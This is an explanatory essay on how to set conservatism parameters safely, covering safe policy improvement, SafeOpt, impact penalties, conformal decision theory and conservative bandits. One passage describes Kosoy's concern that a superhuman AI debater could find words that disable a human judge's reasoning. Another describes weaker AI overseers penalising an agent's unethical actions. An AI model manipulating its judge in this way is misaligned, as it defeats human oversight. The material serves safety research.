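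Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method performs at least about as well as the trusted policy. In randomly generated test problems, it was safer than competing methods and performed better on average. Two later papers relax its requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the trusted policy from the records, with little loss of performance, so the method can be used on records of human decisions, where nobody has written down the policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on changes to the policy that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the policy can change a little even where there are few records.

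### Tuning conservatism weights in offline learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely on past records. Without new trials to correct its mistakes, the learner can badly overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, counters this with a penalty that lowers its value estimates for such actions. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the method more conservative.

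In principle, the designer should choose the weight from the records too. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) points out that most papers instead choose such settings by running the finished policies in the real environment. The original CQL experiments chose the step size this way, and they also started from algorithms that other researchers had already tuned online. Published scores therefore overstate what a designer can expect from records alone. Tuning in the real environment is harmless in a video game, but a hospital that did it would be running the trials that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

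Liu and colleagues tested how well records can replace those trials. They trained 90 CQL policies for Atari games with different penalty weights and training lengths. They used a standard method, fitted Q evaluation, to predict each policy's score from recorded play. The predicted ranking was only weakly related to the true ranking. In a selection test on Breakout and Seaquest, no method consistently did better than picking a policy at random.

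Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy is no easier than evaluating one, even though the designer doesn't need to know how good the best policy is. Their argument uses a selector that can always pick the better of two policies to estimate the value of one policy, which lies between 0 and 1. The selector first chooses between that policy and an artificial one that collects a known reward of 0.5. If it picks the policy of interest, that policy is worth at least 0.5, so the known reward is raised to 0.75 and the selector chooses again. Ten such choices determine the value to within about a thousandth. If the selector needed little data, this evaluation method would too, but for some problems no such method exists.

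Those problems require an enormous amount of data. With A possible actions at each of H steps and an allowed error of e, reliable selection can take on the order of A^(H−1)/e² recorded episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For four actions and eleven steps, A^(H−1) alone is about a million. This bound applies to the hardest cases. Many real problems are easier, such as when all the candidates are equally good and any choice will do.

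Fitted Q evaluation can select a policy with a reasonable amount of data if the records cover the situations and actions that every candidate would produce, and if its model can represent their values. More data is needed when some of those situations and actions are rare in the records. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the data needed to find a near-best policy can grow in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest combination of situation and action. If that frequency drops from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the designer may need ten times as many records.

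Records from a policy that regularly tries every action may not be enough to evaluate a new policy when actions come in long sequences and part of the situation is hidden. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two worlds in which the recorded policy gives each of three actions a probability of at least one sixth at every step. Its choices depend on a small memory of what has happened, and the observations are uninformative until the last step. A new policy is worth 0.25 in one world and 0.75 in the other, but the number of records needed to tell the worlds apart grows exponentially with the number of steps.

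Liu and colleagues also propose a selection method that compares candidates by their Bellman error, the gap between the value a model predicts now and the reward that follows plus the value it predicts next. Its settings can be tuned by ordinary validation, without real trials. But it needs stronger assumptions than fitted Q evaluation. The records have to cover the best possible policy as well as the candidates, and at least one candidate's value estimates have to be nearly right. A model that overstates every value a hundredfold still ranks actions perfectly, but the method would reject it because its Bellman error is huge. On two simple control tasks, the most dependable approach was to shortlist ten policies by fitted Q evaluation and then pick the one with the smallest Bellman error.

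*Offline model-based optimisation* raises the same difficulty for designs instead of policies. An engineer fits a model to a fixed set of molecules with measured scores, then searches the model for a better molecule. An unconstrained search drifts towards molecules whose scores the model overestimates, so conservative methods penalise distance from the data. Prinster and colleagues object that an engineer cannot read a failure rate off the penalty weight, and usually has to make and test the designs to find it. One earlier method filtered designs by a likelihood ratio, but its threshold also had to be tuned.

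Two recent approaches let the engineer state a risk tolerance instead. Fannjiang and Park (2025) treat the choice among design algorithms as a series of statistical tests, much as Learn Then Test does, and aim for a high-probability guarantee. According to Prinster and colleagues, this method requires estimating likelihood ratios between the old and new designs, and errors in those estimates undermine the guarantee. Conformal policy control doesn't need to estimate the ratio because it sets the ratio itself, but it works only with a design program that can report the probability of each design. Neither approach removes the need for coverage in most offline reinforcement learning, where the chains of actions are long.

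### Where the trusted policy never acted

Neither commuter has ever driven the lane with the ford, so no reweighting of their trips can show whether it floods. More generally, *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that for any plan for collecting data in advance, unless the dataset is exponentially large, there are worlds that produce similar data but give a new policy very different values. The records would not reveal a sharp drop in performance that occurs in only one of these worlds.

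Importance weighting can even hide a sharp drop in performance. Suppose a policy sends the second commuter through the ford on half her trips and along the usual road on the other half. The 800 usual-road trips in the records each get a weight of 0.625, so the 32 late ones give an estimated late rate of 2 per cent. The estimate is this low because the records contain no trips through the ford, and the missing trips count as zero loss, the best possible result. If the ford always floods and makes her late, the true rate is 52 per cent.

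The same calculation with punctual arrivals gives 48 per cent, which is exactly right if the ford always floods and too low otherwise, because the missing trips still count as zero and zero is now the worst possible result. Thomas and colleagues score performance this way, from 0 to 1, and note that importance weighting underestimates a policy that takes actions missing from the records. A designer with sparse records is therefore safer adding up good outcomes than bad ones.

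Conformal policy control avoids the ford altogether. It caps the probability of each action at a multiple of the trusted policy's probability, so an action that the trusted policy never takes has a probability of zero under every cap. Baseline bootstrapping has the same effect. Neither method can discover a better road that the commuter has never driven.

Actions that the trusted policy rarely takes are more dangerous than those it never takes, since the cap can let a new policy take them many times more often. Suppose the trusted policy enters a dangerous region in 3 cases out of 1,000, always with a loss of 1, and does no harm otherwise. There is a 5 per cent chance that 1,000 records contain no such case. In that event, at a tolerance of 0.10, conformal policy control could accept a policy that enters the region a quarter of the time. The largest weight would be about 83 and the recorded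 weights would add up to about 750, so the estimated risk would be 83/833, just within the tolerance. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which averages over all possible sets of records, 95 per cent of which include the danger.

The average weight can show that some of the new policy's actions are missing from the records. It should be about 1, because the new policy's probabilities add up to one. In the dangerous-region example it is 0.75, because a quarter of the new policy's actions have no counterpart in the records, and in the ford example it is 0.5, because half have none. When the weights are very uneven, a shortfall of this size could also be due to chance. The average also doesn't show whether the missing actions would turn out well or badly.

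## Starting strict and loosening in small steps

Some designers can't test every setting in advance and have no useful records, but they can try settings one at a time in real use. They can start at the strictest setting, loosen it one level at a time, and measure the true result after each change. They continue while results improve. When a result gets worse, they go back one level and stop.

Loosening in small steps works well in World A of the three-world table. The designer measures 0, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and goes back to the peak at level 3. In World B, her first step gives −1, so she returns to level 0 and never learns that level 4 would have gained 6. In World C, she gains 2 at the first step and loses 20 at the second. Going back to level 1 doesn't undo the loss if it is a leaked database or an injured patient.

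She could fix the problem in World B by tolerating small dips. She would then pass through −1, 3 and −2 on her way to 6. But this wouldn't help in World C, where the results up to level 1 are the same as in World A.

Smaller steps don't protect a designer from a sudden drop in performance either. If she loosens the system by tenths of a level instead of whole levels, performance falls just as far, and she only learns more precisely where the drop is. A run of good results doesn't show whether the next step is short enough, so she has to justify its size in some other way.

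### A margin between acceptable and catastrophic plans

One justification is that catastrophes lie much further out than anything the designer needs. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, turns this idea into a theorem about impact penalties. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who also led the work on attainable utility preservation. The system picks the plan with the highest value of

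utility − impact/R

Utility here is the proxy score, and R sets how conservative the system is. A larger R shrinks the penalty, which makes the system less conservative. R is the inverse of the weight λ in Turner's earlier work.

TurnTrout illustrates the rule with odd jobs, treating hours of work as the impact and dollars as the utility. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, a newspaper route pays $45 for four, and tending a garden pays $15 for one. At a very small R, the worker stays at home. Once R passes 0.05 hours per dollar, the worker mows the lawn. The newspaper route pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours, so the worker switches to it only when R passes 3/25, or 0.12. The worker never tends the garden, because mowing pays more for the same hour.

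As R grows, the penalty matters less, so the system switches only to plans with higher measured impact and higher proxy utility. It never returns to a plan it has dropped. True performance can still collapse when the system switches plans, but the designer may be able to tell how much further R can grow before the next switch.

Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact. Acceptable plans have an impact of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. Catastrophes have an impact of at least 10. For simplicity, every plan with a utility of 0.4 or more is either acceptable or catastrophic.

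- **The earliest catastrophe.** When R is below 10, the penalty on a catastrophe is more than 1. Its net score is negative, so the system would rather do nothing.
- **The latest acceptable plan.** When R reaches 3.33, the penalty on the best acceptable plan is at most 0.3, which leaves a net score of at least 0.4. No plan with a utility below 0.4 can beat that.

The system therefore picks an acceptable plan by the time R reaches 3.33, and R must at least triple from there before it can pick a catastrophe. TurnTrout expresses the margin as a number that can be called the *buffer factor*. If catastrophes can't appear until R is 1 + b times the value at which an acceptable plan is sure to have appeared, the buffer factor is b. With utility between 0 and 1, the criterion is

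(lowest catastrophic impact)/(highest acceptable impact) ≥ (1 + buffer factor)/(utility range of acceptable plans)

In the example, the impact ratio is 10 and the utility range is 0.3. Multiplying them gives 3, so the buffer factor is 2. A designer who doubles R at each step can't jump over the safe stretch, because the first value she tries above 3.33 is less than 6.67.

A refined version of the criterion also uses the utility of the worst acceptable plan, which is 0.4 here. Once an acceptable plan is in place, a catastrophe can add at most 0.6 of utility and must add at least 9 of impact, so the system can't choose it until R reaches 15. That is 4.5 times 3.33, which makes the buffer factor 3.5. (TurnTrout gives it as 4.5, but in the post's own formula that number is one plus the buffer factor.)

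The designer can apply the theorem without a list of the available plans. She also doesn't need to know how badly the proxy overrates a catastrophe, because no utility can exceed 1. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson worried about a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm any penalty. Hobson preferred a hard limit on impact. TurnTrout replied that the bound on utility rules such a plan out.

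She does need the impact ratio, and TurnTrout accepts that her reasons for believing it will be informal. The method is most likely to fail here. If the impact measure gives even one catastrophe only three times the impact of an acceptable plan, the product is 0.9 and the criterion guarantees nothing. The guarantee would also fail if a new capability made a low-impact catastrophe possible.

The team also has to justify its starting value of R. TurnTrout imagines a team that has proved a good buffer and plans to start at R = 1, and asks how it knows that 1 is safe. The buffer is only a ratio, so it doesn't show which values of R are safe. If the team measures impact in units that give acceptable plans 0.01 and catastrophes 0.1, the safe range runs from 0.033 to 0.1, and R = 1 is far above it. TurnTrout suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and increasing R by that amount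 each time. If an acceptable plan has the impact of a million paperclips, this could take more than three million steps. Doubling R each time would take 22 steps and would still be safe with a buffer factor of 2.

The designer must also stop loosening once she has an acceptable plan. In the example, if she keeps loosening and a catastrophe has the highest utility, the system will eventually choose it.

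### A limit on how steep the curve can be

The second justification is smoothness. If performance can't change by more than L points per level, a good result at one setting guarantees tolerable results nearby. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built the safe search method SafeOpt on this idea. If f(s) is the performance at a tested setting s, a new setting s′ is certified when

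f(s) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ safety floor

Under this rule, a designer who sets her floor at the trusted policy's performance can't certify even the smallest step, because f(s) equals the floor at the strict end and leaves her no margin. She has to accept some temporary loss or start from a trusted policy that is comfortably better than her floor.

Suppose she accepts temporary losses of up to 8 points, so the floor is −8, and she knows that performance changes by at most 8 points per level. She moves in half levels, and performance changes evenly between the levels in the table. If she is in World B, her search could go like this:

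| Level tried | Result | Certified up to level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.875 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.625 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.375 |
| 3 | −2 | 3.75 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 (the end) |

She crosses both dips and finds the best setting, which the plain procedure missed. The steps shorten when results are poor and lengthen when they are good.

In World C, the same rule fails badly. Performance drops 22 points between levels 1 and 2, so the assumed limit of 8 points per level is false. After a result of 2 at level 1, the rule treats every level up to 2.25 as safe, but she scores −20 at level 2. With a correct limit of 22, her first step would have been about a third of a level, and if the drop were a steady slope, she would have moved up in small steps without going below −8.

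### How SafeOpt searches

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt works with a range of plausible values at each setting instead of a single result. It gets the range from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, including untested ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the model with the latest measurement.
2. Apply the certification rule, using the lower end of the range in place of f(s).
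3. Among the certified settings, pick out those that could be the best and those that could help to certify new ones.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest range.

Testing settings that might expand the safe region can keep a search from getting stuck at a local peak. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, which runs such tests, with a simpler method that always tried the most promising setting certified as safe. On artificial curves, the simpler method sometimes got stuck because it never tested the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe region. In a test on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt explored much of the region it could safely reach and rarely chose a harmful pattern of electrical stimulation, while a search without the safety rule quickly chose one.

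SafeOpt's guarantee holds with high probability. Like those of similar methods, it covers only settings that the search can reach without crossing an unsafe stretch. In World B with a floor of −1.5, the dip at level 3 is unsafe, so however fine her steps, the designer would have to stop at about level 2.9 and settle for the gain of 3 at level 2. Sui and colleagues point out that no method with the same information could certify any setting on the far side of an unsafe stretch. Recent work such as *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) has the same limit.

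Drug trials are an easier case. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, look for the most effective of several drugs by raising each drug's dose from a level known to be safe. They assume that harm always increases with the dose and that benefit never decreases. Every dose above the first unsafe one is then also unsafe, so the researcher misses nothing by stopping there. This doesn't tell her how far she can safely raise the dose each time, so Wang and colleagues also assume that harm rises by at most one unit per unit of dose. If she is certain that harm at the current dose is at most 0.7, and the limit is 1, she can raise the dose by 0.3.

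### Crossing to a separate safe region

Sometimes a designer can interrupt a trial before it does any harm. The commuter, for example, can test a dangerous route by driving as far as the ford, looking at the water and turning round, without risking the crossing.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) applies this to robots. The method first runs SafeOpt from the initial safe settings. It then learns which positions and speeds a known safe controller can recover from. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the range and monitors the robot. If the robot reaches the border of the recoverable region, the safe controller takes over.

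They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a pole that the controller has to keep upright. The method spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. It then found a second safe region, where the best controller was slightly better than the one SafeOpt had found. The pole never fell. A standard search method that allows failures found an equally good controller in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

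This works only if danger develops slowly enough for someone or something to notice, and a backup can recover from it. A pendulum leans before it falls, but a system can send a confidential file to the wrong person without warning, and no backup policy can recall the file. The proof that GoSafe finds the best setting also requires that the robot never leaves the recoverable region under that setting.

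### Whether anyone knows the limit

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a limit on the curve's steepness, and the ranges from the Gaussian process must also contain the true curve. The width of those ranges depends on an upper limit on the curve's *norm*, a number that grows with the curve's height and with how sharply it wiggles. In their critique of the method, Fiedler and colleagues searched the mathematical literature for a way to derive such a limit from what an engineer typically knows, and found none.

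To measure what happens when the limit is wrong, they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial curve and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting.

| How SafeOpt set the width of its ranges | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| A constant multiplier of 2, a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| The valid formula with a norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
| The valid formula with the true norm | 0 |

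In the last two rows, the allowed failure probability was 1 per cent, or about 100 runs. The designer can't pick a huge norm to be safe, because the ranges then get too wide for her to certify any new setting. She also has little sense of what would count as huge. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that while safety depends on the norm, nobody can ensure that methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

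Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, call the assumption of a known norm "highly unrealistic" and estimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates many random curves that fit the measurements so far and chooses a norm high enough to cover nearly all of them. This instead assumes that the true curve's norm comes from the same distribution as the random curves' norms. If none of the random curves resemble World C, the estimate offers no protection against it.

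LoSBO, an alternative from Fiedler and colleagues, certifies settings using only a limit on steepness and a limit on measurement error. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified setting to try next. If a measurement of 2 could be off by 1 and performance changes by at most 8 points per level, a designer with a floor of −8 can certify the next 1.125 levels. The guarantee is certain rather than probable, and a badly chosen model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting.

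An engineer can at least picture a limit on the curve's steepness, and she may get one from physics or a good simulator. She can't safely estimate it by trial, because each trial would already have to be safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still assumes that the limit and a set of safe starting points are known. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says that finding such a limit is "not trivial". It reports that most applications, including quadrotors and walking robots, still use a constant multiplier of 2 or 3, and says this can produce usefully cautious behaviour even without a valid guarantee. That fairly describes much engineering practice, but it won't satisfy a designer who can't tolerate a single failure.

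Some conservatism settings limit how much the average loss can grow when they are loosened. Raising Prinster and colleagues' cap on likelihood ratios by some factor raises the average loss by at most that factor, as long as the policy doesn't change which situations arise. If the designer is confident that the average loss is at most 0.04 and her tolerance is 0.10, she can multiply the cap by 2.5. Similarly, halving a quantilizer's q can at most double the average loss.

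These limits hold without any knowledge of the world, but they apply to the true average loss, not the measured one. If the true catastrophe rate is 3 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 trials could happen to include no catastrophes, and doubling the cap could then raise the rate to 6 in 1,000.

### Asking the system before each step

The third justification is judgement. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed letting the system help decide whether to loosen its own setting. Her proposal concerns debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. She worried that a superhuman debater could find words that disable the judge's reasoning instead of persuading the judge. To prevent this, each debater would be a quantilizer that picks from the sort of things human debaters say.

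Choosing q is difficult because a setting that is too strict makes the debaters too weak to be useful, while one that is too loose may let them find the dangerous words. Kosoy proposes a sequence of settings that starts very strict and loosens gradually. At each setting, the debaters argue about whether to move to the next one. The process stops when the judge's answer changes from yes to no, and people then use the final setting for the questions they care about. Because running every debate could take too long, a separate system could predict the outcomes.

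In this procedure, unlike the plain one, each step is considered before anyone takes it. It works only if there is a range of settings in which the debaters are strong enough to give good advice but too weak to manipulate the judge. Kosoy thinks such a range probably exists. People can't design sentences that disable a mind and seem unlikely to manage it soon, so she expects finding them to take more optimisation than describing a good plan. A debater arguing to stop could also win by presenting a plan that is better than continuing.

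Kosoy also assumes that the steps don't skip the good range. Suppose it runs from q = 0.03 to q = 0.02. A designer who halves q each time might try 0.031 and then 0.016, which skips it. The debaters at 0.031 may be too weak to see the danger, and those at 0.016 may be able to talk the judge into anything, including the next step. A "yes" from the judge would then be worthless, and the process couldn't correct itself. The looser end of this range is two thirds of the stricter end, so to be sure of landing in it, the designer has to cut q by no more than a third at a time. That ratio is the same kind as TurnTrout's buffer, and Kosoy's argument doesn't give a value for it.

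A debate also can't produce evidence that nobody has. Debaters who know only the results up to level 1 can't tell World A from World C, however clever they are. They can help only if they notice something the designer overlooked, such as a flaw in the proxy or a relevant fact about the world.

Vladimir Nesov objected to Kosoy's focus on tuning q. He thought the main difficulties were defining the proxy and the trusted actions, keeping both open to correction, and deciding what to do when optimisation leads somewhere the proxy no longer makes sense. Changing the proxy and the trusted actions seemed to him a more general approach than adjusting q.

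Kosoy replied that the proxy in a debate is already well defined, because it is the judge's ruling, and that she had made concrete suggestions for the trusted actions. She singled out q because nobody knew how to set it. She also denied that the other approach was more general, because a quantilizer at its loosest takes the best-scoring action, and no change of proxy or trusted actions makes an ordinary quantilizer do that. She added that people can correct the system by modifying it between debates. She conceded that one of her options for the trusted actions, a distribution that favours simple outputs, has its own numbers that someone would have to choose.

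Kosoy and Nesov both have a point. If one in 100 trusted statements is manipulative and those statements score best, every statement made by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be manipulative. If only one in 10,000 trusted statements is manipulative, at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's statements would be. A better set of trusted actions can therefore improve safety far more than a small change in q. But Kosoy is right that someone still has to choose q after settling on the trusted actions, and Nesov's objection includes no method for doing so.

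### The temptation to loosen a little more

Even with a well-justified step size, it is hard to know when to stop loosening. A slightly looser setting always seems to offer a visible gain for a small extra risk, and nobody can tell which step goes too far until someone has taken it. Small steps make this worse because each one is easy to defend, yet ten steps that each raise the risk by 10 per cent multiply it by about 2.6. Competing organisations also have to worry that a rival will take the next step first.

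A designer can resist some of this by writing down a stopping rule before she starts. TurnTrout's theorem suggests a natural rule: stop at the first plan that does the job. She could also limit the total extra risk and count every step toward that limit, so that the risk added by earlier steps leaves less room for later ones. An organisation can still rewrite either rule if it is free to do so, and the pressure to do so will be strongest after a long run of good results.

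## Adjusting the setting while the system is in use

A stopping rule fixes the setting for good, even if conditions later change. A designer who can observe the loss, if any, from each decision, and can bear some losses, can instead keep adjusting the setting for as long as the system runs. She makes it more cautious after a loss and less cautious when nothing goes wrong.

Conformal decision theory, from Lekeufack and colleagues, turns this habit into a rule with a guarantee. If a larger λ is stricter, the rule is

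λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (loss − α)

The loss from decision t lies between 0 and 1, α is the risk tolerance, and η is the step size.

Suppose a courier firm uses the commuter's app in all its vans. A late delivery counts as a loss of 1, and the firm accepts one in twenty, so α = 0.05. The firm starts with an allowance of ten minutes on unfamiliar roads, and λ is the number of minutes it has taken off since. With η = 0.5, each late delivery cuts the allowance by 0.475 minutes and each on-time delivery adds 0.025. Nineteen on-time deliveries therefore undo one late one, so the allowance holds steady only when one delivery in twenty is late.

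### Why the average loss stays bounded

Adding up T updates gives

λ(end) = λ(start) + η × (total loss − αT)

and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ(end) − λ(start)) / (ηT)

The average can therefore be far above α only if λ has risen a long way. Suppose that the system never causes a loss once λ reaches some threshold. From there λ can't rise any further, and a single update raises it by at most η, so it never gets more than η above the threshold. If the threshold is G above the start, then

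average loss ≤ α + (G/η + 1)/T

If the firm's vans are never late on their usual roads, the threshold is an allowance of zero, and G is 10. The bound is then 0.05 + 21/T, which is 0.071 after 1,000 deliveries and about 0.052 after 10,000.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a simple case showing that the bound can't be much tighter. In this case, every decision causes a loss until λ reaches the threshold. For the firm, the first 22 deliveries would be late, and about one in twenty after that. That makes 70 late deliveries in the first 1,000, and the bound allows 71.

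The proof doesn't use the settings between the start and the threshold, so the performance curve can have any number of peaks and dips there. It also doesn't assume that future cases resemble past ones. Lekeufack and colleagues need monotone losses only for a second version of the method, which picks the setting in advance from calibration data.

The proof requires the strictest settings to be safe. If the vans were late on 8 per cent of trips along their usual roads, no amount of tightening would bring the rate down to 5 per cent, and λ would keep rising for ever. Lekeufack and colleagues warn that a safe setting may not exist and that finding one takes knowledge of the field. They also allow for a delay, such as when a van halfway down a country lane can't return to its usual road at once. If the system needs K decisions at strict settings to bring its average loss down, K replaces the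 1 in the bound.

The bound also doesn't cover how useful the system will be. Suppose a week of snow lowers the allowance from fifteen minutes, where vans can use the motorway, to five. As the allowance rises again, the app starts sending vans past the school at about ten minutes. If more than one in twenty vans on that route are late, the allowance will tend to fall again before it is high enough for vans to use the motorway.

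A larger step size shortens the early period of excess losses but makes the setting swing more. With η = 5, the firm's bound after 1,000 deliveries is 0.053, but one late delivery cuts the allowance by almost five minutes.

The method suits losses that are minor and frequent. In a simulated factory, Lekeufack and colleagues used it to set the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picked up items. They allowed 5 per cent of grasps to fail. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within that limit. The robot picked up about as many items as it would have at the fixed speed that gives exactly 5 per cent failures, even though that speed was not known in advance.

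### Setting the weight on a penalty

Overman and Bayati use the rule to set the weight on a penalty modelled on Turner's impact penalty. The system takes the action with the highest value of

proxy score − λ × penalty

Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every available action. An action's penalty is the sum of how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the trusted action. If every other action has some penalty, a large enough λ makes the system always take the trusted action. The strict end is then safe as long as the trusted action causes no loss.

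How large λ must be depends on the overseers. The threshold is at most B/κ, where B is the biggest advantage in proxy score that any action has over the trusted one, and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the threshold is at most 10, as in the courier example. If the overseers barely notice one kind of harm, so that κ = 0.1, the threshold could be as high as 100. The bound after 1,000 decisions would then be 0.251 instead of 0.071.

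Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents behave ethically while pursuing a goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each action for its expected reward in the game. Five overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of problem, such as harm or dishonesty. The trusted action was the one with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The figures below are averages over ten 100-step runs, with λ starting at 0 and η = 0.1.

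| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the trusted action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, although they slightly exceeded the strictest target in both games. A hundred steps is a short run for this rule. With these settings, the average loss can exceed α by a tenth of the final λ. At the strictest target in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the highest λ in each run averaged 0.82, so an excess of eight percentage points would have been possible.

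The effect of the penalty on reward depended on the game. At α = 0.15, the agent in *Hero of Kendrickstone* earned as much reward as it did with no penalty, while the agent in *Pendragon Rising* lost about a fifth of its reward.

The results have two weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, so any it missed counted as zero. The theorem assumes a loss of at most 1, but a single action can add several violations. The labels cover 13 kinds of violation, so the 1 in the bound could be as high as 13, which matters in a run of 100 steps.

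### Late, noisy and missing losses

The courier firm may hear about a late delivery only when the customer complains. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss arrives within D decisions, the delay adds at most D/T to the bound. With D = 100, the firm's bound is 0.171 after 1,000 deliveries and 0.062 after 10,000.

Random errors in the reported losses mostly cancel out over time, but consistent ones don't. If a judge scores every loss 0.03 too low, the true average can stay 0.03 above the target indefinitely.

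Unreported losses can do more damage. Suppose customers complain about only one late delivery in five, and the firm counts the rest as on time. The rule then keeps complaints to 5 per cent of deliveries while up to 25 per cent are late. The firm could instead phone a random tenth of its customers and update the setting only after those calls. The bound would then apply to the deliveries it checked, which fairly represent the rest, but the early excess would take ten times as many deliveries to fade.

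### Paying for departures in advance

Conformal decision theory tightens the setting after a loss. A *conservative bandit* instead saves up good performance before it takes a risk. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the result of the one it picked. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent behind its usual revenue at any time. The constraint, which must hold after every round, is

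total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the trusted policy over the same period

Here α is the share of the trusted policy's performance that the company is willing to lose.

Suppose the old page earns 10 a day and α = 0.1. The constraint requires only 9 a day, so each day with the old page adds 1 to the company's surplus. A new page that might earn nothing could reduce the surplus by 9 in a day, so the company can try it for a day after nine days with the old page. If the new page earns 12, the trial adds 3 to the surplus. Once the company is confident that the new page earns at least 9 a day, it can use it every day.

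Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, then checks whether the bank would stay above zero under pessimistic estimates. If not, it uses the trusted option for that round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to options described by their features, such as personalised adverts. It proves that the total reward lost to this caution stays below a fixed limit however long the learner runs.

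In practice, these learners can stay with the trusted option for far too long. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the delay to overly pessimistic estimates of the surplus, the amount by which a learner's total reward exceeds the required minimum. In their simulation, a learner that knew its true surplus did almost as well as one with no constraint. Their own algorithm counts the rewards it has received, minus a margin for luck, and considers every option the estimated surplus allows instead of only the most promising one.

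Uncertainty about the trusted option causes further delay. Suppose the new page is identical to the old one, and the company knows only that they earn between 8 and 12 a day. Comparing the new page's worst case with 90 per cent of the old page's best case gives 8 − 0.9 × 12 = −2.8, so the trial looks too expensive. But identical pages earn the same amount, so the trial would add at least 0.8 to the bank. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) evaluates both options under the same assumptions. In one set of simulations, this cut the share of rounds spent on the trusted option from 88.2 to 19.4 per cent. Also reassessing earlier choices with the latest data cut it to 0.5 per cent. When the past records covered only the trusted option, the first change cut the share from 94.1 to 91.8 per cent, and adding the second cut it to 12.1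 per cent. Cheng's guarantee assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features and don't drift.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the method to learners that see only which of two items a person prefers. The better items in the pairs must together score at least a set fraction of what the trusted policy would have scored. When a riskier pair could break that limit, the learner shows the trusted item next to one it is still learning about, so it keeps learning. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, an unconstrained learner's cumulative score fell to 0.839 of the trusted policy's and stayed below the floor of 0.95 for about 100 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 0.991, but its total shortfall from the best possible choices was 1.39 times as large. Deb and colleagues tuned both learners outside the range their theory covers, so the simulations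 support the method but don't test the theorem.

Banking works less well when actions change the situation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the trusted policy may not refill the budget straight away. For example, a van that gets lost has to find the road again before it can follow its usual route.

### What happens at a cliff

When nothing goes wrong, the conformal rule keeps loosening the setting. Suppose the courier firm's only danger is the flooded ford, which the app starts using when the allowance reaches twenty minutes. The allowance climbs from ten to twenty in 400 punctual deliveries, and then a van gets stuck. The rule cuts the allowance by 0.475 minutes, but after 19 more punctual deliveries it is back at twenty and the next van gets stuck. After 10,000 deliveries, about 480 vans have been stuck in the ford, and the average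 loss is 0.048, which is within the tolerance.

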